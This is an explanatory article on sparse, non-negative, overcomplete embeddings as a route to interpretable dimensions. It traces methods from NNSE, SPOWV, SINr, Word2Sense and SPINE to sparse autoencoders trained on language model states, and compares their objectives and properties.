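# Sparse, non-negative, overcomplete embeddings as a form of interpretability

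## Word vectors, and what it means to read a dimension

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word, an image or the internal state of a neural network. Items with related meanings get similar lists, so a computer can compare meanings by arithmetic. Each position in the list is a dimension, and every item is measured on the same dimensions, so the 57th number for "pear" can be compared with the 57th number for "lawyer". In most embeddings, a person who compares items along a single dimension finds no recognisable meaning. This is still true of current systems. Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, describe today's text embeddings as difficult to interpret and consider this most serious in legal and medical uses.

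Sparse, non-negative, overcomplete embeddings are one attempt to remedy a defect in ordinary word vectors. In a sparse embedding, most of an item's values are zero. A non-negative embedding has no values below zero, and an overcomplete one has more dimensions than the input vectors. For words, Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell's *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding* (2012) began this line of work by introducing NNSE. Later methods that address the same defect include Sparse Overcomplete Word Vectors (SPOWV, 2015), SPINE (2018), SINr (2021) and the sparse autoencoders that researchers now train on the internal vectors of language models. The defect is easiest to see from how ordinary word vectors are made.

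### From word counts to vectors

Word embeddings rest on an idea that the linguist Zellig Harris put forward in 1954: words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. The raw material is a table with a row for each word and a column for each context, where a context may be a neighbouring word or a whole document. Raw counts favour words and contexts that are common everywhere. Researchers therefore often convert them to positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI), which compares how often a word *w* and a context *c* occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

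PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

PPMI(w, c) = max(PMI(w, c), 0)

The appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) gives a small example with four words, five contexts and 11,716 co-occurrences from Wikipedia. "Cherry" accounts for 486 of these and the context "pie" for 512, so the two would co-occur about 21 times by chance (486 × 512 / 11,716). They co-occur 442 times, which is 20.8 times as often, so their PPMI is log₂ 20.8, or 4.38. "Cherry" and "computer" co-occur twice, compared with about 207 times expected by chance. Their PMI is −6.7, which PPMI replaces with zero.

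The negative values are thrown away because they are hard to estimate reliably. Suppose two words each have a probability of one in a million. Showing that they occur together less often than chance means showing that their joint probability is significantly below one in a trillion, which takes an enormous corpus. Jurafsky and Martin add that it isn't clear people could judge "unrelatedness", so there may be nothing to check such scores against.

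A row of PPMI values is already sparse and non-negative. It is also readable in a simple sense, since the column for "pie" means "occurs near *pie*". But as Murphy and colleagues point out, it doesn't capture synonymy. If one word often occurs near "lawyer" and another often occurs near "attorney", those contexts don't make the two words' rows more similar, because "lawyer" and "attorney" are separate columns.

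Singular value decomposition (SVD) provides this by compressing the table X. It first writes X as a product, X = USVᵀ. U has a row for each word, S holds the singular values (how much of the table each dimension accounts for, largest first), and Vᵀ converts dimensions back into contexts. Keeping only the *k* largest singular values merges columns that rise and fall together and discards much of the noise. Eckart and Young proved in 1936 that no other table built from *k* dimensions comes closer to X in squared error. The result is X ≈ AD, where each row of A is a word's new vector and D is a dictionary of directions, one per dimension, whose weighted sum approximates the word's original row.

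Murphy and colleagues built such a model from roughly 40,000 of the most frequent English word forms. They counted the words' grammatical relations in 16 billion words of web text and their appearances in 10 million web documents. They compressed each table of counts to 1,000 dimensions with SVD, joined the results, and compressed again. The final vectors did best on tests of word similarity and categorisation at around 200 to 300 dimensions. At 300 dimensions they were completely dense, meaning that each of the 35,560 words in the model had a non-zero value on every dimension.

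### The case of "pear"

In one of these SVD models, the nearest neighbours of "pear" are all fruits: *mango*, *plum*, *cranberry*, *blueberry* and *melon*. But the dimension on which "pear" has its largest value has *action*, *records*, *government*, *record* and *search* at its positive end, and *sound*, *need*, *s*, *species* and *award* at its negative end. Murphy and colleagues drew five dimensions at random from the 300-dimension model and found similarly unrelated top words, such as *well, long, if, year, watch* and *plan, engine, e, rock, very*.

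So the vector as a whole places "pear" among the fruits, while its strongest single dimension has nothing to do with fruit. In *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017) took 300-dimension vectors from GloVe, a widely used embedding method, and measured how 110 human-made word categories are distributed along each dimension. Words for jobs average 0.38 on dimension 221, but the whole vocabulary averages 0.37 there, so the high average is not evidence of an association with jobs. On dimension 57 they average 0.44 against −0.05 for the vocabulary, so that dimension does carry information about jobs. Words for cars have an average close to the vocabulary's on dimension 133, but they cluster more tightly, with a standard deviation of 0.15 against 0.35 for all words. A reader who inspected only the top of that dimension would miss the cars,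 since they sit near the middle. Meaning in a dense vector is spread over many dimensions, uses both positive and negative values, and need not show at the extremes.

### Why the axes are arbitrary

The explanation is geometric. Let R be any rotation of the space in which the word vectors lie. Rotating and then rotating back changes nothing, so RRᵀ is the identity matrix, and

(AR)(RᵀD) = A(RRᵀ)D = AD.

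The rotated word vectors AR and the rotated dictionary RᵀD therefore rebuild the table exactly as well as before. The rotation also preserves the dot product of any two word vectors *a* and *b*, since (aR)(bR)ᵀ = aRRᵀbᵀ = abᵀ. It therefore preserves their lengths and their cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths, even though the individual coordinates change.

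An invented case with two dimensions and a rotation of 45 degrees makes this concrete:

| Word | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 1, rotated | Dimension 2, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pear | 4 | 0 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| melon | 3 | 0 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| lawyer | 0 | 4 | −2.83 | 2.83 |
| attorney | 0 | 3 | −2.12 | 2.12 |

Before the rotation, dimension 1 is about fruit and dimension 2 is about law. Afterwards, "pear" and "lawyer" tie for the highest value on dimension 2. The cosine between "pear" and "melon" is still 1, and the cosine between "pear" and "lawyer" is still 0, so any program that uses only similarities will behave identically on both versions. With 300 dimensions, a rotation can blend hundreds of themes, and neither the fit to the data nor the quality of the neighbours would reveal the blending.

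Rotation can also make the dimensions of real word vectors easier to interpret. In *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, Park, Bak and Oh (2017) trained 300-dimension vectors on Wikipedia with skip-gram, the method behind the word2vec software. They then rotated the vectors with techniques that psychologists use to make questionnaire results easier to interpret. These techniques search for the rotation that leaves each word, or each dimension, with a few large values. Rotation left the scores on a similarity test (0.374) and on tests of semantic and syntactic analogy (0.668 and 0.652) unchanged to the last printed digit, but it changed the top words in the dimensions. The top words in a random dimension of the original vectors were *householder, asked, indicted, there, ethnic*, while those in a random dimension of the rotated vectors were *twitter, facebook, youtube,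 myspace, internet*.

Readable axes let a person say where a similarity comes from, even when the similarities themselves are unchanged. A cosine is a sum with one term for each dimension, and *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) examines those terms. Independent component analysis (ICA) picks axes that are as statistically independent as possible. On ICA axes, the cosine between "ultraviolet" and "spacecraft" is 0.260, and a single axis about space contributes 0.155 of it. For "ultraviolet" and "light", an axis about the spectrum contributes 0.296. On the axes that principal component analysis (a close relative of SVD) produces, the total for each pair is the same, but no single term is as large, and the terms don't explain the similarity in a way a person could describe.

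The freedom is wider than rotation, and not all of it preserves cosine similarities. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, show that any invertible matrix can replace R, provided its inverse replaces Rᵀ, and that this holds for word2vec and GloVe as well as for SVD. Only rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale preserve cosine similarities. Stretching one dimension more than another changes them but leaves the fit intact. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found an extreme case in a linear model of users and items, where one permissible stretching makes every item perfectly dissimilar to every other. A different penalty during training removes the problem, and so, according to *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026), does holding all vectors to unit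 length.

*Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (Zobnin, 2017) notes that SVD's axes are unique up to order and sign if the singular values are all different and none is zero. Zobnin applied SVD to several sets of Russian word vectors and found that the first few axes often made sense: function words, surnames, foreign words, characters from fairy tales. Further down, the singular values are nearly equal, so the axes are poorly defined. SVDdistinguishes axes by the share of the table they account for, and there is no reason why that should match a theme, as the "pear" example shows.

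The most important qualification is that when the data are themselves sparse, they can show which axes are the right ones. Statisticians have objected to rotation for most of a century, arguing that if all rotations fit equally well, no set of axes can be singled out as the real one. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, answer that this objection assumes bell-shaped (Gaussian) factors. A cloud of points with independent Gaussian coordinates of equal spread is round, so rotating it changes nothing. A theorem of Maxwell's implies that no other distribution of independent coordinates has this property. If each underlying factor is zero for most items, the points lie along lines extending from the center, and these lines show where the axes belong. Rohe and Zeng prove that a factor that is zero more than five-sixths of the time always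 has tails heavy enough to meet the main condition that Varimax, the most popular rotation method, needs to find the right axes. In a collection of 300,000 *New York Times* articles, they found such lines at odd angles to the SVD axes, and Varimax brought the two into alignment.

The invented table shows the same pattern on a small scale, with half its entries zero before the rotation and none afterwards. Both versions have the same fit and similarities, but a preference for zeros would select the readable one. This doesn't guarantee that sparse axes will be meaningful. The proof assumes that independent sparse factors generated the data, and whether that is true of word meanings is an empirical question.

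### What counts as readable

"Interpretable" has many senses in machine learning, but a fairly narrow one in this literature. *From Communities to Interpretable Network and Word Embedding* (Prouteau, Dugué and Guillot, 2024) defines interpretability as people's capacity to make sense of the dimensions of an embedding space. Each dimension should work as a theme described by a consistent set of words, and each word should have only a few themes. *Sparser is better* (Guillot, Prouteau and Dugué, 2023) distinguishes readable dimensions from readable vectors. A dimension is readable if its highest-scoring words belong together. A word's vector is readable if a person can make sense of all its active (non-zero) dimensions, and the paper suggests a limit of about ten. An embedding can therefore have readable dimensions but unreadable vectors, for example if every theme is clear but each word has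 two hundred of them.

NNSE's vector for "pear" is a good example of readable dimensions. Its strongest dimension, with a weight of 0.84, has *raspberry*, *peach*, *pear*, *mango* and *melon* as its top words. The next, at 0.25, has fruits in the plural. The weights then drop to 0.10 for a dimension of trees (*birch, fir, spruce, pine*), 0.08 for assorted foods and brands, and 0.07 for *patties, slices, cubes, tacos*. A reader can tell from this list that a pear is a fruit, something to eat and a kind of tree. However, the first two dimensions differ mainly in grammatical number, and the last is harder to name than the others.

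Here people infer the theme afterwards from a dimension's top items. Researchers check the inference with the word intrusion test, in which people look for an odd word planted among the top words. Sparse autoencoders can be read in the same way. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) trained one on the vectors of a document search system, collected the passages that most activated each dimension, and had a language model summarise what the passages shared. Oda and colleagues instead fix the meaning first by making each dimension a yes/no question, such as "Is it about health?", with 1 or 0 as the answer. No one has to guess a theme, though a person may have a great many questions to read.

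Knowing what each dimension stands for doesn't explain a model's decisions. Suppose a program uses word vectors to sort legal complaints and rejects one. A clear theme for dimension 57 doesn't reveal whether the program relied on that dimension. Tools such as LIME, which fits a simpler model to imitate the program's output, and SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed, address the reasons for the rejection after the fact. Prouteau and colleagues contrast such tools with embeddings that people can inspect directly, and prefer inspectable embeddings where possible. But the two kinds of knowledge are complementary, because a SHAP score for dimension 57 is of little use to someone who doesn't know what the dimension stands for.

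The contrast is also not sharp. SPINE counts as interpretable by design in this literature, yet it is a second network trained on top of finished word2vec vectors. It produces a readable code but leaves the word2vec vectors as opaque as before.

### Two lists of three

Prouteau and colleagues name three properties that most interpretable embeddings share, and trace them to NNSE:

1. A high number of dimensions, because a few themes cannot cover a large vocabulary on many subjects.
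2. Sparsity, of vectors and of dimensions alike, because a dimension can hold to one theme only if most words take no part in it.
3. Non-negativity, because storing what a word is not alongside what it is wastes space, and, they add, psycholinguistic experiments suggest that it is inefficient for people too.

The list descends from one in Murphy and colleagues' introduction. For cognitive plausibility, they wanted a feature set that stores only positive facts, covers a wide range of feature types, and has only a few features active for each word. Their examples are that wheels belong to vehicles and antennae to insects, and that people don't need to remember that dogs have no wheels. The items in the two lists match one to one, but the 2012 list described how a mind might plausibly store concepts, while the 2024 list described what makes a vector space legible. Neither list includes overcompleteness.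 NNSE's largest version compressed 2,000 input dimensions into 1,000, so it was not overcomplete.

The abstract of the 2012 paper also lists "three desirable properties", but they are different ones: sparse, effective and interpretable. Guillot and colleagues mix the two lists, giving the 2012 criteria as sparseness, positivity and performance. Because the abstract's list includes interpretability, a claim that its properties make an embedding readable would be true by definition. A designer can build in many dimensions, with few active and none negative, and then test with people whether readable themes follow.

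## How the methods build in the three properties

The factorisation X ≈ AD leaves infinitely many pairs of A and D that fit the data equally well. Most methods for readable embeddings keep the factorisation and add restrictions that exclude nearly all of those pairs. An algorithm adjusts the codes A and the dictionary D to minimise an objective, which includes a term for the error in rebuilding the input. Other terms, or fixed limits on A and D, make the codes sparse and non-negative. The designer usually picks the number of dimensions before training instead of including it in the objective.

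### Factorising the data: NNSE

Murphy and colleagues gave NNSE a table X with 35,560 rows, one per word, and 2,000 columns. The columns were the SVD dimensions of the grammatical and document counts. NNSE could have run on the counts themselves, but the compressed table is less noisy and takes far less computing. The objective is

minimise over A and D: Σᵢ ( ‖Xᵢ − AᵢD‖² + λ‖Aᵢ‖₁ )

subject to ‖Dⱼ‖ ≤ 1 for every row j of D, and Aᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every entry of A.

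Xᵢ is the input row for word i and Aᵢ is its code. The first term is the squared error in rebuilding the row. The second is the L1 penalty, which is λ (here 0.05) times the sum of the absolute values in the code.

The L1 penalty is what makes the codes sparse, and a case with a single dictionary direction *d* of length 1 shows how. Let *p* be the dot product of the input *x* and *d*, which measures how far *x* points along *d*. The squared error ‖x − ad‖² equals ‖x‖² − 2ap + a², so the part of the objective that depends on the weight *a* is a² − 2ap + λa. It is smallest at p − λ/2, or at zero if p − λ/2 is negative, since the constraint allows nothing lower:

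a = max(0, p − λ/2).

With λ = 0.05, a direction whose match with the input, *p*, is 0.025 or less gets a weight of exactly zero, and every other weight is 0.025 too small. A squared penalty, λa², would instead give a weight of p/(1 + λ), which is smaller than *p* but is zero only if *p* is zero.

The constraint on A makes the codes non-negative and also adds zeros. If *x* points away from *d*, so that *p* is −0.5, a method that allowed negative weights would set the weight to −0.475, while NNSE sets it to zero.

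The limit on the length of the dictionary rows prevents the algorithm from lowering the penalty just by rescaling. Without it, the algorithm could double a row of D and halve the matching column of A, which would halve that column's penalty without changing the product AD or adding any zeros. The entries of D can be positive or negative, unlike in Hoyer's non-negative sparse coding (2002), from which NNSE derives. Some must be negative because the SVD columns contain negative numbers, which non-negative weights on non-negative entries can't produce.

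Finding the best A and D together is hard because the objective isn't convex, so it can have several separate low points. But finding A with D fixed is a convex problem, and so is finding D with A fixed. The algorithm therefore alternates between finding the best codes for the current dictionary and improving the dictionary for those codes. Murphy and colleagues used an online version by Mairal and colleagues (2010), which is guaranteed to converge, though not necessarily to the best overall solution. They ran NNSE with 50, 300 and 1,000 dimensions, and noted that it could also produce more dimensions than the input has.

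### Recoding finished vectors: SPOWV and Word Equations

SPOWV takes dense vectors that someone has already trained and rewrites them. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, applied it to four sets: GloVe and skip-gram vectors of length 300, another English set of length 50, and a multilingual set of length 48. With words as rows, as in NNSE, the objective is

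minimise over A and D: Σᵢ ( ‖Xᵢ − AᵢD‖² + λ‖Aᵢ‖₁ ) + τ‖D‖²

The first two terms are the same as in NNSE. The last term replaces the fixed limit on the dictionary with a penalty on its size, and Faruqui and colleagues set τ to 0.00001 to keep the directions close to length 1. SPOWV is overcomplete because they made the codes 10 or 20 times as long as the input vectors: 3,000 dimensions for the two 300-dimensional sets, 500 for the 50-dimensional set, and 960 for the multilingual set. They chose λ and the code length based on scores on a word-similarity test, considering only settings that left at least 90% of the code entries at zero.

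SPOWV has two versions. Method A solves the objective as it stands, so its codes can contain negative values. Method B requires the codes to be non-negative and then replaces every positive value with 1, so that a word either belongs to a dimension or doesn't. Searching directly for the best codes of zeros and ones would be intractable, because 100,000 words and 1,000 dimensions give 100 million yes/no choices. Replacing the values afterwards avoids that search but loses information about how strongly a word belongs to each dimension.

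The paper is inconsistent about what method B requires to be non-negative. The text applies the constraint only to the codes, but the objective printed just below it also applies it to the dictionary. *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) repeats the stricter version when describing SPOWV. The version in the text is more plausible because GloVe and skip-gram vectors contain many negative numbers, which a non-negative dictionary and non-negative codes cannot reproduce. The published update rule also removes negative values only from the codes.

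That update rule also can set entries of a code to exactly zero, whereas ordinary stochastic gradient descent adjusts them in small steps and tends to leave them only close to zero. For each entry, Faruqui and colleagues keep a running average of the gradient of the reconstruction error alone. If the average is no larger than λ, changing the entry would reduce the error by less than it would add to the penalty, so the rule sets the entry to zero. Otherwise the entry gets a value that reduces the error. In the non-negative version, any negative result also becomes zero.

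Most of the paper's experiments, including the word intrusion test, use method A. Its evidence that people can interpret SPOWV dimensions therefore comes from sparse, overcomplete codes whose values can be negative.

In SPOWV the directions have no names until a person looks at their top words. Templeton (2020), in *Word Equations*, avoids this by fixing the dictionary D in advance, using the vectors of 3,000 nouns, verbs and adjectives, plus 11 grammatical directions such as the average vector of all nouns. The input is a 300-dimension vector from fastText, a relative of word2vec. The program measures the word along the grammatical directions, subtracts that part, and codes the remainder with the same squared error and L1 penalty as SPOWV. Because D is fixed, the problem is convex, and the standard solver FISTA finds the best code. At the setting Templeton uses most, a word has about 20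 non-zero values, which can be negative. For example, the code for "carbon" begins with 0.79 for *nitrogen*, −0.38 for capitalisation and 0.3 for *fossil*. The built-in names can also mislead. The top words on the dimension named *shall* are *henceforth*, *herein*, *hereafter*, *thereof* and *hereby*, which suggests a formal tone more than the meaning of "shall".

### Working from counts: SINr and Word2Sense

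SINr derives its dimensions from a network of words instead of fitting a dictionary. Prouteau and colleagues first turn a collection of texts into a network in which each word is a node and each link is weighted by how often two words occur near each other. They leave out words that have fewer than three characters or occur fewer than 20 times, and they delete every link with a PMI below zero. The Louvain algorithm then divides the nodes into communities, and each community becomes one dimension. The algorithm looks for a division with high modularity, meaning that much more of the links' weight falls inside communities than expected from the nodes' overall numbers of links. A setting called γ controls how fine the division is, so it sets the number of dimensions only indirectly.

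The value of word *u* on dimension *i* is the share of its links that lead into community *i*:

NRᵢ(u) = (weight of u's links to community i) / (total weight of u's links)

In the paper's small example, a node has four equal links, three to its own community and one to another, so its code is (0.75, 0.25). No value can be negative, since each is a ratio of counts. A word's values add up to 1 because each of its links leads to exactly one community. A value is zero when the word has no links to the corresponding community. Sparsity therefore comes from the network itself, helped by the PMI filter, rather than from a penalty or threshold.

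SINr produces vectors with 4,460 dimensions for a vocabulary of 20,814 words from the Open American National Corpus, and 8,454 dimensions for 58,687 words from the British National Corpus. These vectors are longer than SPINE's, but they are still a compression, because each word's original row in the network has one entry for every word in the vocabulary.

Prouteau and colleagues also describe SINr-MF, a variant closer to NNSE. It fixes the communities and uses gradient descent to find the codes that best rebuild the network from them. It minimizes only the squared error, with no non-negativity constraint or sparsity penalty. It scales poorly to text, so the word embeddings use the ratio above.

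*Word2Sense* (Panigrahi, Simhadri and Bhattacharyya, 2019) gets its dimensions from latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a probability model for finding topics in documents. *Word2Sense* treats all the words that occur near a given word as one document. The model assumes that each nearby word comes from two random draws: a sense from the given word's mix of senses, and then a word from that sense's list. Fitting the model to counts of nearby words recovers both the mixes and the lists. Panigrahi and colleagues start with 3,000 senses and merge near-duplicates until about three quarters remain. They keep the 75 largest values for each word and rescale them to add up to 1. The values are non-negative because they are built from probabilities, and keeping only 75 of them guarantees sparsity. The three strongest senses of "bat" are about the animal, smoking (presumably through British American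 Tobacco) and cricket.

### An autoencoder for words: SPINE

SPINE replaces the solver in NNSE and SPOWV with a small neural network. An encoder turns a dense vector *x* into a code *z*, and a decoder turns the code back into an approximation *x̃* of the vector:

z = f(xWₑ + bₑ)

x̃ = zWₒ + bₒ

Subramanian and colleagues trained it on the GloVe and word2vec vectors of 15,000 frequent words, expanding them from 300 dimensions to 1,000. The rows of Wₒ are the dictionary, so the decoder serves as D. The new part is the encoder, a learned formula that computes a code in one pass. Each encoder unit computes the same kind of function as NNSE's solution for a single direction, max(0, p − λ/2), which is a weighted sum of the inputs, minus a constant, with negative results set to zero. With many overlapping directions, a solver also accounts for what the other directions already explain, which a one-pass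 encoder can only approximate.

Subramanian and colleagues attribute SPINE's success to neural networks being more expressive than linear factorisation. This is doubtful, because both methods rebuild the vector as a weighted sum of directions. For a given dictionary and a convex objective like SPOWV's, a solver can find the best possible codes, so no encoder can improve on them. SPINE's different objective is a more likely explanation.

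The function *f* makes the codes non-negative. It is a capped ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and numbers above 1 into 1, and leaves the rest unchanged. Subramanian and colleagues ruled out the sigmoid, another common choice, because it never reaches exactly zero. An ordinary ReLU has no upper limit, and one of SPINE's sparsity terms needs values between 0 and 1. The objective adds three losses, all with equal weight in the final version:

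Reconstruction loss = average over words of ‖x − x̃‖²

Average sparsity loss = Σₕ max(0, ρₕ − ρ*)²

Partial sparsity loss = average over words of Σₕ zₕ(1 − zₕ)

The reconstruction loss has the same role in SPINE as in NNSE, but SPINE also adds random noise to the input vector during training, and the network has to recover the original. This makes SPINE a "denoising" autoencoder. Adding noise gave slightly sparser codes at a similar reconstruction error.

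In the average sparsity loss, ρₕ is the average value of dimension *h* over all the words, and ρ* is a target of 0.15. A dimension adds to the loss only if its average is above the target. The L1 penalty has no target for individual dimensions. Suppose four words are coded in two dimensions, each with a 1 in one dimension and a 0 in the other. If all four have their 1 in the second dimension, the averages are 0 and 1. If two words have their 1 in each dimension, both averages are 0.5. The L1 penalty is the same in both cases, but the average sparsity loss falls from 0.7225 to 0.245, so it favours spreading the words across dimensions. When Subramanian and colleagues replaced their two sparsity losses with an L1 penalty, the dimensions' top words were less coherent at the same reconstruction error.

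However, a few strong values can have the same average as many weak ones. Four words with a value of 0.5 each have the same average as two words at 1 and two at 0. The partial sparsity loss is 0.25 per word in the first case and zero in the second. It pushes values below 0.5 towards 0 and values above 0.5 towards 1. Neither loss fixes the number of active dimensions for any one word, although the paper calls SPINE a "k-sparse" autoencoder, which suggests such a limit.

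Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings using an automatic score for how well a dimension's top words belong together, while keeping the reconstruction error below a limit. Faruqui and colleagues had tuned SPOWV for word similarity, so part of SPINE's lead over SPOWV in tests with people may come from this difference in tuning.

### Sparse autoencoders on the states of large models

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, list NNSE, SPOWV, SPINE and the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of language models as one body of work on getting sparse, readable codes out of distributed representations. The formulas support this. A recent example is Gemma Scope 2, a large collection of SAEs for the Gemma 3 language models, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced on 19 December. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write the encoder and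 decoder as

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

These are SPINE's equations, apart from notation. The input *x* is now an internal state of the language model, meaning the numbers the model computes at one layer for one token (a word or piece of a word). The columns of W_dec are the dictionary. SAEs differ mainly in σ, the function that determines which dimensions are active, and in the penalty that goes with it.

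**ReLU with an L1 penalty.** Like NNSE, the early SAEs for language models used separate mechanisms for non-negativity and sparsity. The ReLU removes negative values, and the L1 penalty produces zeros. The design is still in use. *EXPOSE* (Witte, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) applied it to images of prostate tissue. A vision model turned each small image patch into 768 numbers, which the SAE recoded into 3,840 dimensions. Witte and colleagues then averaged the codes of all the patches from a tissue sample. A dimension is active in the average if it is active in any patch, so the code for a whole sample has fewer zeros than the codes for its patches.

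**TopK.** The L1 penalty makes every active value too small, as the 0.025 in the NNSE example shows. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this with TopK, which keeps the *k* largest values and sets the others to zero. This removes the need for a sparsity penalty, so the main loss is just the squared error. One of the *k* largest values could still be negative, so Gao and colleagues added a ReLU to guarantee non-negative codes. The ReLU made no visible difference in training, since the largest values are almost always positive.

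"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" trained a TopK SAE with 16 million dimensions on GPT-4's internal states. At such sizes, many dimensions can go dead, meaning that no input activates them any more. Up to 90% did so in experiments without countermeasures. The paper reduced this to 7% in its largest SAE by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a small extra loss that trains dead dimensions to reconstruct the remaining error.

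**JumpReLU.** Gemma Scope 2 gives each dimension its own positive threshold, which training adjusts. A value above the threshold passes through unchanged, and any other value becomes zero. The threshold thus ensures that the codes are non-negative, and the active values don't shrink. The penalty depends on L0, the number of active dimensions. This number changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and training relies on an estimate of the gradient near each threshold. In its simplest form the penalty is λ × L0. McDougall and colleagues replaced it with

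λ × (2/L*) × (L0 − L*)²

where L* is the number of active dimensions they want. If L* is 50, a code with 50 active dimensions has no penalty, while one with 100 has a penalty of 100λ, and so does one with none. The penalty therefore discourages codes with too few active dimensions as well as codes with too many.

TopK gives every token the same number of active dimensions, while JumpReLU lets the number vary. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses TopK SAEs with exactly 50 active dimensions per token for Llama and Qwen models, and a JumpReLU SAE that varies around a target of 50 for Gemma. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose JumpReLU for the Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 directions and targets of 80 and 160. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026)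 uses a two-sided version of JumpReLU to represent opposite features, whereas the other designs here all produce non-negative codes.

Several parts of SPINE have counterparts in Gemma Scope 2. Both use squared error as the reconstruction loss. SPINE's average sparsity loss limits a dimension's average value across words, and Gemma Scope 2 has a secondary penalty on dimensions that are active for too many tokens. SPINE's partial sparsity loss has no direct equivalent, but Gemma Scope 2's threshold has part of the same effect because it removes values between zero and the threshold. Values above the threshold can be any size, whereas SPINE pushes high values towards 1. Gemma Scope 2 also keeps every dictionary direction at length 1, much as NNSE limits its dictionary rows. SPINE has no such rule, but it does add noise, which Gemma Scope 2 does not.

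The more important difference is what a vector represents. SPINE has one vector for each word, so its output is a finite table with an entry for "bat". A language model computes a new state each time "bat" occurs, and the state depends on the text before it. "Bat" in a cricket report and "bat" in a zoology textbook can therefore have different codes. These states also don't form a fixed list, and Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE on 40 billion tokens. A one-pass encoder is most useful here, since solving a separate optimisation problem for every token would be very slow.

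People interpret such a dimension by reading passages rather than a list of words, so its theme may be something that no single word expresses. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop" but not for "stop" in general. SAEs trained on finished text or image embeddings are an intermediate case. The SAE in *Decoding Dense Embeddings* takes one vector for a whole passage, and the one in EXPOSE takes one vector for each image patch.

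### Which methods are overcomplete

Whether a method is overcomplete depends on the number of dimensions in its input as well as its output. If Murphy and colleagues had given NNSE their 300-dimension SVD vectors, the same 1,000 dimensions would have been overcomplete. SINr and Word2Sense start from rows with one entry per vocabulary word, so they could hardly be overcomplete at any practical size. The overcomplete methods all start from vectors that another system has compressed.

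| Method | Input size | Output size | Sparsity device | Sign rule | Strictly overcomplete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSE | 2,000 | 50, 300 or 1,000 | L1 penalty | Codes non-negative, dictionary free | No |
| SPOWV, method A | 48 to 300 | 500 to 3,000 | L1 penalty | None | Yes |
| SPOWV, method B | 48 to 300 | 500 to 3,000 | L1 penalty | Codes non-negative, then 0 or 1 | Yes |
| Word Equations | 300 | 3,011 | L1 penalty | None | Yes |
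| SINr | 20,814 or 58,687 | 4,460 or 8,454 | None; zero where a word has no links | Shares of links, never negative | No |
| Word2Sense | 255,434 | About 2,250 | Only the 75 largest values kept | Probabilities, never negative | No |
| SPINE | 300 | 1,000 | Average and partial sparsity losses | Capped ReLU, values from 0 to 1 | Yes |
| ReLU SAE of Witte and colleagues | 768 | 3,840 | L1 penalty | ReLU | Yes |
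| TopK SAE of Gao and colleagues | One GPT-4 state (length unpublished) | 16 million | Only the *k* largest values kept | ReLU, almost never needed | Yes |
| JumpReLU SAEs of McDougall and colleagues | One Gemma 3 state (length varies by model) | About 16,000 to 1 million | Thresholds and a penalty on L0 | Positive thresholds | Yes |

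## Why many dimensions

Embeddings in this line of work have from 50 to 16 million dimensions. The main reason to use many is to cover the range of themes in a vocabulary, which include fruit, law, cricket, chemistry and Indian cities. If each dimension is to represent only one theme, there must be at least as many dimensions as themes. Murphy and colleagues wanted a wide range of feature types for the same reason, and they add that very specific words may need longer descriptions than generic ones.

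An embedding needs many dimensions if each one is to represent a single theme. Three hundred real numbers are more than enough to give 40,000 words different vectors, and SVD does this well. But SVD uses every dimension for every word, so "pear" and "lawyer" differ in their values, not in which dimensions they use. With so few dimensions, each one has to represent several themes to cover the whole vocabulary.

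Dimensions in NNSE are shared in this way even though its codes are sparse. With 50 dimensions, the average dimension is active for 6,422 of the 35,560 words, or 18% of the vocabulary. Few themes are that broad, and Murphy and colleagues suggest that each of these dimensions is a mixture of concepts. The average falls to 3,419 words with 300 dimensions and 1,818 with 1,000. The average word has 9 active dimensions in the smallest version, 29 in the middle one and 51 in the largest, so a longer code also describes each word in more detail.

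### Many is not the same as overcomplete

Coverage is a reason for an embedding to have many dimensions, but not to have more than its input. NNSE has 1,000 dimensions and is not overcomplete, while one of the SPOWV embeddings is overcomplete with only 500.

The case for overcomplete codes comes from research on vision and signals. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) proposed that V1, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see, uses such a code. The directions in an overcomplete dictionary overlap, and a sparse code uses only the ones it needs for a given image. Olshausen and Field define overcompleteness slightly differently from usual, comparing the length of the code with the *effective* dimensionality of the input, which is the number of directions in which the inputs really vary. By that standard, it is less clear that NNSE is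 overcomplete. Its 2,000 input columns came from two tables about the same words and probably overlap, though Murphy and colleagues don't report by how much.

The main argument for many dimensions is that when directions outnumber input dimensions, they can specialise in a larger variety of the features in the data. Lewicki and Sejnowski make this argument in *Learning nonlinear overcomplete representations for efficient coding*, and tested it by mixing three or four sparse sources into two channels. The learned directions matched the true ones every time, whereas a dictionary of two directions could not have matched them all. Lewicki and Olshausen (1999) point out that principal and independent component analysis have this limit because neither allows more directions than input dimensions.

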